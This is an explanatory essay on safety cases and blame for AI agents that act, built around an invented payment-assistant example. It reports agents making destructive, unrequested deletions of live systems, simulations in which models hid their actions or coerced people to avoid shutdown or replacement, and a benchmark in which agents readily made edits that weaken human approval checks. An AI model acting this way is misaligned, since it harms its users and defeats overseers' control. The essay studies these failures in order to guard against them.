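| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 65.0% | 45.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | 67.1% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 81.4% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | 64.8% | 26.8% |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | 61.4% | 10.7% |
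| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | 93.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The score is the rate of harmless changes minus the rate of unsafe ones, with this difference multiplied by the share of harmless tasks that the model completed correctly. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the difference is 68.8 points and the share is close to 100%, which gives a score of 68.5%. If the difference is negative, as with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the score is zero.

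The safe agency score matters because an agent can avoid unsafe changes by doing nothing. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's Codex harness instead of their own, its unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%. But its safe agency score fell to 0.6%, because it hardly changed any files.

Other changes of harness made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more unsafe changes in Claude Code than in the researchers' harness (24.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed above 90% in two other harnesses. The harness can still matter, but it only prevents edits that somebody has configured it to prevent, and Bisconti and colleagues found that the tested configurations did not reliably protect even important policy files. They expect fairly ordinary controls, such as a filter on what the agent may write, to stop many of these attacks.

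### Requests that weaken supervision

The highest success rate, 93.3%, was for requests that would weaken people's control over AI systems, like the one about the approval requirement. No model's rate was below 70%. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each scenario only once per model, and the percentages for individual models suggest there were only about ten such scenarios. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that the result may partly reflect how they designed the scenarios. These requests look like routine office work, and a model may not detect that a small edit removes a safeguard.

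The same could happen to the payment assistant. If it can edit the file that makes the program wait for the clerk's click, an employee in a hurry could turn design B into design C by asking the assistant to change that file. The researchers conclude that human oversight should not depend on a file the agent is allowed to change.

In these scenarios, a person asks for the harmful change, whereas Replit's agent acted against its user's instructions and the PocketOS agent deleted a volume nobody had mentioned. *Boiling the Frog* cites both incidents as reasons for testing what agents do, but it measures whether an agent complies with a harmful request. An agent could refuse every such request and still delete the wrong volume while trying to fix something else.

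The title refers to the idea that people accept gradual changes they would reject if made all at once. Attacks succeeded less often in the first turn than after a few harmless requests, which fits this idea. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, rarely complied when the risky request came early, but complied in 72% of the scenarios with the slowest build-up. However, the early and late requests belong to different scenarios, so their content may explain part of the difference.

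### Refusing in text and refusing to act

Developers have put much work into training models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, but a model that refuses to write something harmful may still do it with a tool. Bisconti and colleagues offer a rough comparison for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In a text-only benchmark that disguises harmful requests with unusual writing styles, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 8.9% of the time. In *Boiling the Frog*, the success rate for these dangers was 40%.

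This is suggestive at best, because the two benchmarks do not contain the same requests. An agent in *Boiling the Frog* might have to edit a laboratory's review procedure so that it no longer flags restricted biological agents. A model might refuse to explain something dangerous because it recognises the subject, but make this edit because it looks like clerical work. The difference would then come mostly from the type of request rather than the tool.

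A cleaner test would give the same model the same request in two separate conversations, asking it in one to write out the weakened procedure in its answer and in the other to save it to the file. If the model refused only in the first, the tool call would probably explain the difference. The researchers would have to check the file as well as the answer, since an agent may write a reassuring reply and make the unsafe change anyway.

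### Agents that exceed their limits

Other tests examine whether agents do harm that nobody asked for, which is closer to what happened at PocketOS. Kasneci and Kasneci describe simulations in which researchers put leading models under pressure. Some models hid what they were doing or tried to coerce people, in order to preserve their goals or avoid being shut down or replaced.

Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that these results do not establish how common such behaviour is in real use. Most office tasks may involve no comparable pressure. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the PocketOS agent was protecting itself. It apparently deleted the volume to fix a login problem, so a test for scheming might not have revealed the danger.

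Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a model may comply under one set of tools, incentives and monitoring but not under another, so a deployer that adds a payment tool cannot rely on the developer's tests alone.

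## What a safety case must show when the system acts

The top-level claim of a safety case for design A of the payment assistant could be that the assistant presents an account as verified only if someone at the company has confirmed it with the supplier. An assessor can test this by comparing the assistant's advice with the company's records.

For design C, the claim has to cover the effects of the assistant's actions. The company might claim that no fault in the assistant can commit more than 100,000 euros to accounts the suppliers do not own. (All figures for the assistant are invented.) The claim includes an amount because the company can't promise that a language model will never order a wrong payment, but it can limit how much money goes out before somebody notices.

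### Six supporting claims

The figure of 100,000 euros comes from two limits. The payment program sends at most 50,000 euros a day to supplier bank accounts that the company has used for less than a month, and staff find any wrong payment within two working days. At worst, a fraudster receives the full daily amount twice. If the daily limit applied only to the first payment to an account, later payments to the fraudster would not be capped. If staff took ten working days to find a wrong payment, the fraudster could receive 500,000 euros.

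| Supporting claim | What the company must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The assistant can read invoices and order payments, but cannot change the supplier list or its own limits | A list of every password and token within its reach, and failed attempts to exceed its rights |
| Limits on amounts | The payment program enforces the daily limit whatever the model requests | A review of the program's code, and tests with many orders at once |
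| Independent check | A program that does not use the model compares each account with the one the supplier confirmed | Forged invoices planted among real ones |
| Detection | Staff find a wrong payment within two working days without relying on the assistant's reports | Timed drills, including some in holiday weeks |
| Reversal | The bank holds payments to new accounts for three working days, and the company can cancel them | A written agreement with the bank, and trial cancellations |
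| Recovery | Staff can stop the assistant and pay genuine invoices by hand | An exercise with the assistant switched off |

The claims depend on one another. If the bank held payments for only one day, the company could still detect every wrong payment within two days and cancel every payment on hold, as claimed, but the money could already be gone by the time it detected the error. Recovery needs its own evidence because getting the money back doesn't pay the real supplier. PocketOS got its data back, but only after its customers had spent a weekend without their bookings.

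IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a test that could support a claim about permissions. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an agent that answers staff questions at a property company. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights and, from each one, asked indirect questions about data that account should not see. For example, a user with access only to property data asked about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. In a similar test of the payment assistant, a tester would try to get it to edit the supplier list.

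None of the six claims requires the model to be good at recognising forgeries. The limit of 100,000 euros would hold even if the model accepted every forged invoice. But the company also needs to know how often it would suffer such a loss, which requires evidence about the model.

### Why good answers are not enough

Suppose the developer gives the model 10,000 test invoices and it judges 9,980 of them correctly. If the test invoices resemble real ones, this result supports the claim for design A quite directly. It doesn't show whether the assistant in design C pays an invoice twice when the bank's website fails to respond and the assistant tries again. The model's judgement would be correct both times, because the invoice is genuine and the account belongs to the supplier.

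*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers on testing agents and related systems, and describes several assumptions of ordinary software testing that hold less well for agents. Engineers usually combine evidence about the parts with tests of a limited number of interactions, but an agent's failures often arise from how its planning, memory, tools and users interact. An agent may also take different steps from the same starting point, so one successful run is weak evidence. Its behaviour may drift as its memory and surroundings change. The survey found 105 papers mainly about agents' behaviour but only 14 mainly about whether evidence remains valid over time. These counts measure the amount of research on each subject, not its quality.

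Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that developers who have tested a model on its own still have to test it in the workflow where it will run. IMDA advises testers to check whether an agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. A tester could connect the payment assistant to a copy of the bank's system, cut the connection halfway through a payment, and then check the balance of the supplier's test account.

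Tests of answers are still useful for design C because they help estimate how often the model will request a wrong payment, and so how often the company will depend on its other safeguards.

### Rules on tool calls

Doshi and colleagues turned the requirements for their calendar agent into four types of rules, which a program outside the agent applies before a call runs. The first column of examples below is theirs, and the second applies the same types of rules to payments.

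| Type of rule | Calendar agent | Payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details must not flow into an email | The assistant must not pay an account that appears only on an invoice |
| Require | After each change to an event, every attendee must receive one email | After each payment, the supplier's contact on file must receive a notice |
| Allow | The first such email to each attendee needs no approval | A payment under 5,000 euros to an account in use for over a year needs no approval |
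| Ask for confirmation | The user decides whether an email may include private information | The clerk approves the first payment to a newly confirmed account |

Developers could make these rules stricter by blocking all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. That would prevent the leak but probably also stop the notices that another rule requires, since the agent has to list the events to find a clash. A looser approach is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

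The program must also be able to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling every tool with what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified. The program can then block private data from any tool that sends information outside the company, and prompt the user when a label reads "unsure". In the payment example, an account number from an invoice would be untrusted, while one from the supplier list would be verified. The program could apply the rule without interpreting the invoice, but the rule would fail if a label were wrong.

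The researchers checked their design with Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their model contains the tools, the messages between them, and the labels on each message. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that is not authorised to receive it. Alloy's analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. Under the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

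This is stronger evidence than successful test runs, because the search covers every sequence within the limit. But the search checks a description of the system, which assumes that the labels are correct and that no call bypasses the rules. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls, so a deployer would need separate evidence that the running software matches the description.

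They also restrict the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. A calendar agent can be forbidden to send medical details to people outside a meeting, because its task doesn't require it. A general-purpose assistant may have to send the same details to a specialist to book an appointment, so the same rule would stop it from doing its job.

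### When the developer doesn't know the tools

The developer of a general-purpose model has to make a safety case before it knows which tools and permissions deployers will add. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers may have to write cases for specific applications rather than for general release. That helps if the developer also builds the application, but many deployers build their own.

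The system boundary may be unclear even in a safety case for a single company. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals against its developers' wishes. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

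Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse this case as a customer would. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people and which wanted to write its software with a coding agent. They found three obstacles:

- The case covered only use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight.
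- It concerned severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep the damage from faulty code below $10 million.
- Its authors and reviewers had found objections that nobody had resolved.

In the paper's words, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The team could not make a convincing case for using the model throughout RobotCorp, so it narrowed the plan to a coding agent for product developers. Even then, it decided to pay for more safeguards and evidence, and postponed the decision to deploy. RobotCorp is invented, so its case can't show how often real customers face these obstacles, but the first two would apply to any customer outside Google whose potential losses are below a billion dollars.

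Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a conditional safety case with the model. The full argument then has three parts:

1. The developer shows that the model behaves as claimed if certain conditions hold.
2. The deployer shows that those conditions hold in its own system.
3. The deployer shows that the model's behaviour and its own safeguards together keep the system acceptably safe.

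Suppliers in other industries already work this way. A component that complies with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, comes with a safety manual. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a car part without knowing which car it will go into, as long as the supplier states its assumptions about how the part will be used. The railway standard EN 50129 has similar conditions. Barrett and colleagues also want AI developers to describe how their models can fail, so that customers don't have to work this out themselves.

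For the payment assistant, the developer might claim that the model requests payment to an account outside the supplier list for at most one invoice in 10,000. The conditions might be that the deployer uses the tested version, processes invoices only in the tested languages, and does not let the assistant change the supplier list. A deployer can check each of these conditions, but not one such as "adequate human oversight", which would let the developer blame the deployer for almost any accident. A developer could also set so many conditions that no customer met them all, in which case the safety case would be valid but would not apply to any customer's system.

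### One permission too many

Suppose the company lets the assistant edit the supplier list because the clerk is tired of entering new suppliers by hand. A forged invoice arrives with a new account number. The assistant assumes the supplier has changed banks, updates the list and orders the payment. The independent check compares the account number with the list the assistant has just updated and finds a match.

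The assistant still pays only accounts on the list, so the developer's claim may still be literally true. But the assistant has added the fraudster's account to the list, so the claim no longer protects the company. The developer's argument has no logical error, since it applied only if the assistant could not change the list. The second part of the argument has failed, because the deployer can no longer show that this condition holds.

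The extra permission also undermines other safeguards. If staff check the bank statement against the supplier list, they will find nothing wrong, and the company may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier complains a month later. By then, the bank's three-day hold on the early payments will have expired. If the fraudster keeps sending invoices, the daily limit would allow up to 1,050,000 euros in payments over 21 working days, more than ten times the amount in the company's claim.

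Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, analyse this kind of failure mathematically. In their system, an agent must submit every tool call with a proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The researchers prove that the contract then holds for any agent, even a malicious one, provided their assumptions about the rest of the system are true. One assumption is that the agent can act only through the Airlock. An agent with its own access to a mailbox, for example, could send a message that never appears in the Airlock's records.

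However, the argument can still hold when the agent has some extra permissions. Ciliberto and colleagues accept access outside the Airlock if the analysis covers everything the agent could do with it and none of it breaks the contract. The payment assistant's case would probably still hold if the assistant were also allowed to look up exchange rates. The deployer therefore has to examine what the agent could do with each new permission before granting it. The RobotCorp team included the agent's permissions in the system boundary and required a new check before an updated agent could add code to the company's products again.

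### How Singapore divides the duties

Singapore's framework for agents is a current example of how to divide this work. Its digital ministry (MDDI) launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, companies do not have to follow it but remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

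Version 1.5, from May 2026, distinguishes model developers, providers of platforms, tools and finished systems, deployers, and end users. IMDA assigns most of the work to the deployer. The deployer should choose a suitable task, limit the agent's tools and data, test the agent, monitor it, and require human approval for irreversible actions such as payments. Where possible, it should enforce limits in software outside the model instead of writing them into the model's instructions. A change of model or tools should trigger a review.

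IMDA recommends contracts for duties that the deployer can't perform alone. The deployer should agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and ask for features such as access keys with limited rights and logs of tool calls. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These steps resemble the deployer's part of a conditional safety case, but the framework does not require developers to publish the conditions under which their models are safe. A bank may be able to negotiate for that information, while a small company will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

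One of the framework's case studies comes close to design C. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits and records the attempt. It also prevents the agent from accessing salaries and bank account numbers, so the agent can't replace an employee's account number with a fraudster's. The company in the previous example gave up this protection. The director approves the payroll before the agent has calculated it, so this approval alone could not catch an error within the limits. The description comes from Terminal 3 itself and includes no figures on errors or blocked payments.

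### When every step is permitted

Rules on tool calls may still not prevent a bad outcome if each step is harmless in itself. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people authorise tasks and software checks single operations, but harm depends on the operations' combined effect. A user may approve 47 steps without seeing where they lead. Huang acknowledges that Singapore's framework goes beyond approval checkpoints, but finds that it doesn't explain how to detect when a series of permitted steps is leading to a result that nobody authorised.

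Huang's examples are not ideal for this argument. They include the Replit deletion and a 13-hour Amazon outage that began when a coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment. In each case, a rule against a single destructive operation could have prevented the harm. A better example would be a payment assistant that pays 300 genuine invoices at once to get a 2% discount for early payment. Every supplier, account and amount is correct, but the payments leave the company unable to pay its staff on Friday.

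One reply is that a rule can cover the state of the whole system instead of a single call. The company could forbid any payment that would leave too little in the bank for wages. The program would then allow the early payments but stop the first one that broke this rule, even if it was for only ten euros. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel agent with a total budget of 2,000 euros, including fees. The agent can choose the price and order of its bookings, but must prove before each one that the total will stay within the budget. An ordinary program could check a simple sum like this without a proof. Proofs are more useful for conditions that are too complicated for a program to decide, because checking a proof is easier than finding one.

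Such a rule works only if the records match reality. Ciliberto and colleagues express this as a formula:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

Here w is the state of the world and s is the system's record of it. If the record describes the world correctly, ρ(w, s), and satisfies the contract, C(s), then the world must be safe in the sense the parties intended. The deployer has to show both that this implication is true and that the record stays correct while the agent works. If a hotel charges a fee that nobody has recorded, the agent can overspend while the record shows it within budget. The implication is false if the contract leaves out something the parties care about. For example, a contract that mentioned only wrong accounts would permit all 300 early payments.

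A second reply, which Huang attributes to Google DeepMind, is to give an agent a task only if software can verify the outcome. The company might specify that the assistant must pay every invoice due this week exactly once, to the supplier's own account, and leave enough money for wages. Such checks are feasible for invoices, but requiring them would rule out many open-ended tasks that people want agents to do. The software also has to verify the outcome before the harm becomes irreversible.

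STPA offers some protection too, because its hazards are states of the whole system. An analyst who had listed "the company cannot pay its staff" as a loss would have looked for ways correct payments could cause it. The objection therefore defeats a safety case that only lists permitted calls. The objection is harder to answer for outcomes that nobody thought to list. For those, the company has to rely on limits on how much the assistant can do in a day, staff who notice unusual patterns, and enough time to reverse the payments.

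## Cause and blame when no human makes the final decision

If design C of the payment assistant pays a fraudster despite its safeguards, people will ask who is responsible. They may be asking who caused the loss, who had a duty to prevent it, or who deserves blame, and these questions can have different answers.

Suppose the clerk in design B approves the forged invoice from a form that shows only the supplier's name and the amount. The clerk helped cause the loss, because the money would not have left without that approval, but hardly deserves blame for missing a number that the form did not show. Suppose also that a colleague was meant to phone suppliers about new accounts and didn't bother. Most people would say this colleague failed to prevent the loss rather than caused it, but would still blame the colleague more than the clerk.

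In law, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility, as Tony Honoré explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). An employer may have to answer for an employee's wrong without having caused the harm, because the employer bears that risk. Someone who causes harm may owe nothing if they did nothing that the law forbids or attaches liability to. So proving that software made the final decision doesn't settle who is legally responsible for it.

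### When a later choice breaks the chain

Every harm has countless causes, if a cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened. When an AI system pays a forged invoice, the forgery, the model's training and the existence of banks are all causes in this weak sense. In a 1959 book, Hart and Honoré described how people pick out a few of these as "the" causes. One principle is abnormality. People attribute a fire to a dropped match and not to the oxygen in the room, because the oxygen is always there. Another is choice. If somebody freely and knowingly decides to do the harmful thing, people usually don't treat earlier contributors as having caused the harm. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports both principles.

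When an AI system only gives advice, the principle of choice usually shields it from blame, because a person decides whether to act. If a chatbot explains how locks work and the user picks a neighbour's lock and steals a bicycle, people trace the theft to the user and usually not to the chatbot, because the user knew what they were doing and could have left the bicycle alone. If the user instead asks an agent to fetch a parcel, and the agent unlocks the neighbour's door through a security app, no human makes a later decision that could break the causal chain between the agent and the unlocked door.

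The agent's own "decision" doesn't count as one either. John Gardner, in another survey, *Causation in the Law*, points out that criminal lawyers treat someone who kills with a spring-gun, a gun fired by a tripwire, as having killed directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. By analogy, an agent is part of the means by which somebody acted. The analogy applies only to the directness of the connection, because a person who sets a spring-gun usually means to hurt someone, while a company that installs design C means to pay its suppliers.

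The advantage of advice is smaller than the bicycle example suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Causation in the Law*, English and American lawyers hold that a later person's act breaks the chain of causation only if that person meets several conditions. They must be a responsible adult, act for a motive that the earlier contributor did not supply, and not be forced to act by threats or a legal duty. Normally they must also intend the harm or be reckless about it, and carelessness is not enough.

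The clerk in design A fails this test, because paying was an honest mistake, and so the payment does not break the causal chain. The clerk paid because the assistant recommended it and did not want to enrich a fraudster. The payment would break the chain if the clerk had recognised the forgery and paid anyway for a share of the money.

A human intermediary's decision doesn't always break the causal chain. If a clerk could have compared the old and new account numbers but overlooked the difference, the clerk was careless and may deserve some blame. Whoever supplied the bad recommendation still contributed to the loss.

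Four circumstances weaken the claim that the reader of advice made a free choice:

- **Foreseeable reliance.** Gardner suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they give them an opportunity to do. The lock lesson gave the user an opportunity. The assistant's recommendation gives the clerk a reason, and the company bought the assistant so that clerks could rely on it.
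- **Deception.** Criminal lawyers call a deceived person an "innocent agent" and treat that person much like a mechanism. The fraudster deceives the clerk through the assistant, and so is directly responsible in every design. The developer has not deceived anybody on purpose, but cannot point to the clerk's informed choice, because there wasn't one.
- **Pressure.** A clerk whose manager threatens dismissal for late payments may notice something odd and pay anyway.
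- **No real chance to decide otherwise.** The form may leave out the account number, or the clerk may have only a few seconds.

The fraudster does meet the conditions for breaking the causal chain, since the fraudster empties the account after the payment, on purpose and for private gain. The company could argue that the fraudster alone caused the loss. Even if that is true, the company may have had a duty to keep fraudsters out, just as a night guard who leaves a warehouse open is still to blame when a thief freely chooses to steal from it.

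### The responsibility gap

With no clerk in design C, it may seem that nobody is left to blame. The philosopher Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this worry its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. Some machines learn while they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do.
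3. In a growing number of cases people cannot supervise these machines, because the machines are too fast, know more than the supervisor, or would cost too much to watch.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. Some machines will therefore cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes her or him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. It may be possible to prove that the lift will work well in the long run, but Matthias points out that such a proof doesn't show how it will perform on any particular afternoon.

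Premise 2 fits design C only loosely. Most companies use a language model whose internal numbers stay fixed between updates, so the assistant does not learn from each invoice the way the lift learns from each passenger. The problem of prediction remains, though, because nobody can tell from those numbers which forgeries the model will accept.

Premise 3 is weaker in the payment example. Matthias considers the reply that a human expert could check the machine's work, but dismisses it because his example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, is meant for places without an expert. The payment company has a clerk and chose to stop asking the clerk, presumably to save money. It could have kept asking the clerk about new accounts only.

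Premise 1 is ambiguous because the company could foresee that the assistant would accept some forged invoices, but not that it would accept this one on this Tuesday. The company could also limit what each forged invoice would cost. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because it does not rule out an error. But people commonly blame others for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, doesn't know which child will run into the road. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it is arguably the main one for design C.

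### Both sides in 2026

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, restate the gap for agents that can create other agents. A user lawfully asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for copying, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue software. Mukherjee and Chang write that "the AI's autonomy becomes a shield" for the user, the deployer and the developer. They want to remove that shield by using the agent's observable features, such as its safety design, as evidence about the people behind it. They think courts can close this gap in existing legal doctrines.

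Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, goes further. His theory places responsibility on whoever receives something and chooses to act on it, so software that accepts a model's suggestion and runs a tool is responsible for doing so. He argues that such a decision may not be traceable to any particular human, and imagines society treating agents first as objects, later as minors, and eventually as responsible individuals. But he also gives an agent's owner "ultimate responsibility", which seems to leave a human responsible even when the decision can't be traced to one. In design C, for example, the owner is easy to find even if nobody can trace how the model came to accept the forgery.

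*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues more modestly that it is hard to blame one individual because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent. But people rarely have complete control over anything, and difficulty in blaming one person does not rule out blaming several. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open who is at fault, but the candidates it names are people who made choices, including the outsider who made a harmful request and the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer's command line.

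These choices are the basis of the opposing view. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that "autonomous" has two meanings. Engineers mean that a system runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers after Kant mean that a being can give itself moral principles and answer for them. A report that blames an agent's "autonomous behaviour" treats the first meaning as the second and hides the people involved. When an agent deletes a live system, people have defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

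Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, traces responsibility further back, to the people who produced the model's training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safety tests. Singhal argues that the model's judgement comes from theirs, but concedes that training can produce behaviour none of them anticipated, and holds people accountable only according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

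By that standard, the choices are not equally important. The manager who connected the model to the bank knew it would pay invoices, but a worker who once ranked two answers about cooking did not. The reply to Matthias is therefore strongest for permissions and deployment, and weaker for training, where thousands of people each made a tiny contribution. It also leaves a small gap, because there may be no one to blame if a careful developer and a careful deployer limit every risk they could reasonably foresee and the agent still causes harm in a way nobody had imagined. Matthias notes that society already bears the cost of some accidents without finding a culprit. In such cases people can still decide in advance who will compensate the victims.

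### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a different tank, which stayed full, misled the operators into believing there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error.

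The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. But the designers had left out the indicator, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. The headline was therefore misleading about who was to blame, even though it was roughly right about one cause.

The clerk in design B could easily end up in the same position. After the fraud, the company's records include the clerk's approval of the payment at 10:42, but not that the clerk had under half a minute for each invoice or that the form left out the account number. Medsker and Virmani argue that a required approval often gives an organisation both a legal defence and a person to blame. They too hold that real oversight requires information, time and authority, and add that the software itself must enforce a refusal.

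Medsker and Virmani's own example shows how hard it is to place blame correctly. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025, Amazon called the outage "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have prevented the failure. Probably nobody could have stopped the deletion once it began, but somebody could have narrowed the permissions beforehand. Amazon also required two people to approve such changes when engineers made them, and somebody could have applied that rule to its AI agents too. If the engineer had no say in either, Amazon blamed an employee for a decision the company had made.

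Blame can also move in the opposite direction. Singhal describes a reversed crumple zone, in which people say that the model "went rogue" and overlook the institutions behind it. A company that has lost money through design B could tell its suppliers that the clerk approved the payment, or that the AI made a mistake. Both statements would be true, but they would leave out the manager who chose the form and the workload.

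A clerk who has twenty minutes for each invoice, is shown both account numbers, and clicks without looking is not a crumple zone when blamed, because the task was possible. People also seem to feel this difference themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight of AI, participants who had no choice felt less responsible than those who had one. Feeling less responsible doesn't prove that someone is less responsible, but a company that asks for approval without offering a choice may get clerks who feel that the outcome is not their concern.

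### Who answers for design C

Suppose an employee tells the assistant to pay this week's invoices, and it pays the forged one. The fraudster intended the loss and deserves most of the blame. That leaves the question of who else should answer for the loss, perhaps to a supplier who went unpaid.

The employee set a harmless goal and had no control over the assistant's access to the bank, so they deserve little blame unless they ignored a warning or switched off a check. An employee who asked the assistant to pay every invoice at once and skip the checks would deserve more blame, because that request would itself create the risk.

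The company that deployed the assistant bears more responsibility. It gave the assistant access to the bank, removed the clerk, and decided how much money could go out before anyone checked. It could have measured the error rate by planting forgeries. It also had a duty to pay its suppliers, whatever software it used.

The developer's share of the blame depends on what it knew and what it told the company. A developer that honestly stated how often the model accepts forged invoices, and warned against unlimited payments, has done much of what it could. A developer shares the blame if it advertised the model as safe for unsupervised payments, or found the weakness and didn't disclose it. Medsker and Virmani place developers closest to the harm because developers set a system's goals and initial permissions. That fits a finished payment product with broad default permissions, but it fits less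 well when a company buys a general-purpose model and sets up the bank connection itself, since the developer may not know about the connection.

Gardner warns against assuming that these shares add up to a fixed total, so that one contributor's shrinks whenever another's grows. A gunman who kills has done no less because someone hired him. Similarly, a developer's concealment does not excuse a company that never tested the assistant.

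### How people attribute cause and blame

Ordinary people don't necessarily divide responsibility this way. Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American adults, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read an invented story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on measures including how far it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

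In the first experiment Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. The AI scored 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, against 42 and 45 for Brown. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided, with these average ratings:

| What the AI decides | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method: the user orders the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
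| The method only | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The difference depended on who chose the harmful method. The AI's closeness to the harm cannot explain it, because the AI carries out the hacking in all three versions. Once the AI had chosen the method, letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank. Participants rated the human about 92 for causing the losses, compared with 79.5 for an AI that had done the same thing. They apparently saw a human's choice as more of a cause than a machine's, much as Hart and Honoré would expect.

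The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer has released the AI to beat competitors even though tests showed it could attack banks. Participants rated the developer and Brown about equally as causes of the losses, but blamed Brown more. In the other version, Brown asks the AI only for money and leaves it unsupervised, and the developer has skipped the tests. Participants rated this developer and the AI about equally as causes. Adding the developer lowered Brown's ratings, and the drop was significant in the second version, but the AI's ratings hardly changed. The developer behaved badly in both versions, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge a careful one.

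The last experiment split the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the AI chose the method, the tool scored 78 for causing the losses, the language model 69, and Brown 25. Brown had scored 51 when the story described a single AI system. His request was equally harmless in both versions, so describing the AI as two parts seems to have halved his score. A company that describes its payment assistant as a planner, a checker and a payment module may unintentionally make the people involved look less responsible.

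Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans, especially developers, causally responsible. This shows that people are willing to assign responsibility, but Matthias asked whether doing so is just, and in Elish's cases people assigned it too readily. Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive rather than normative. Participants also gave the AI high blame ratings, although it cannot compensate anyone.

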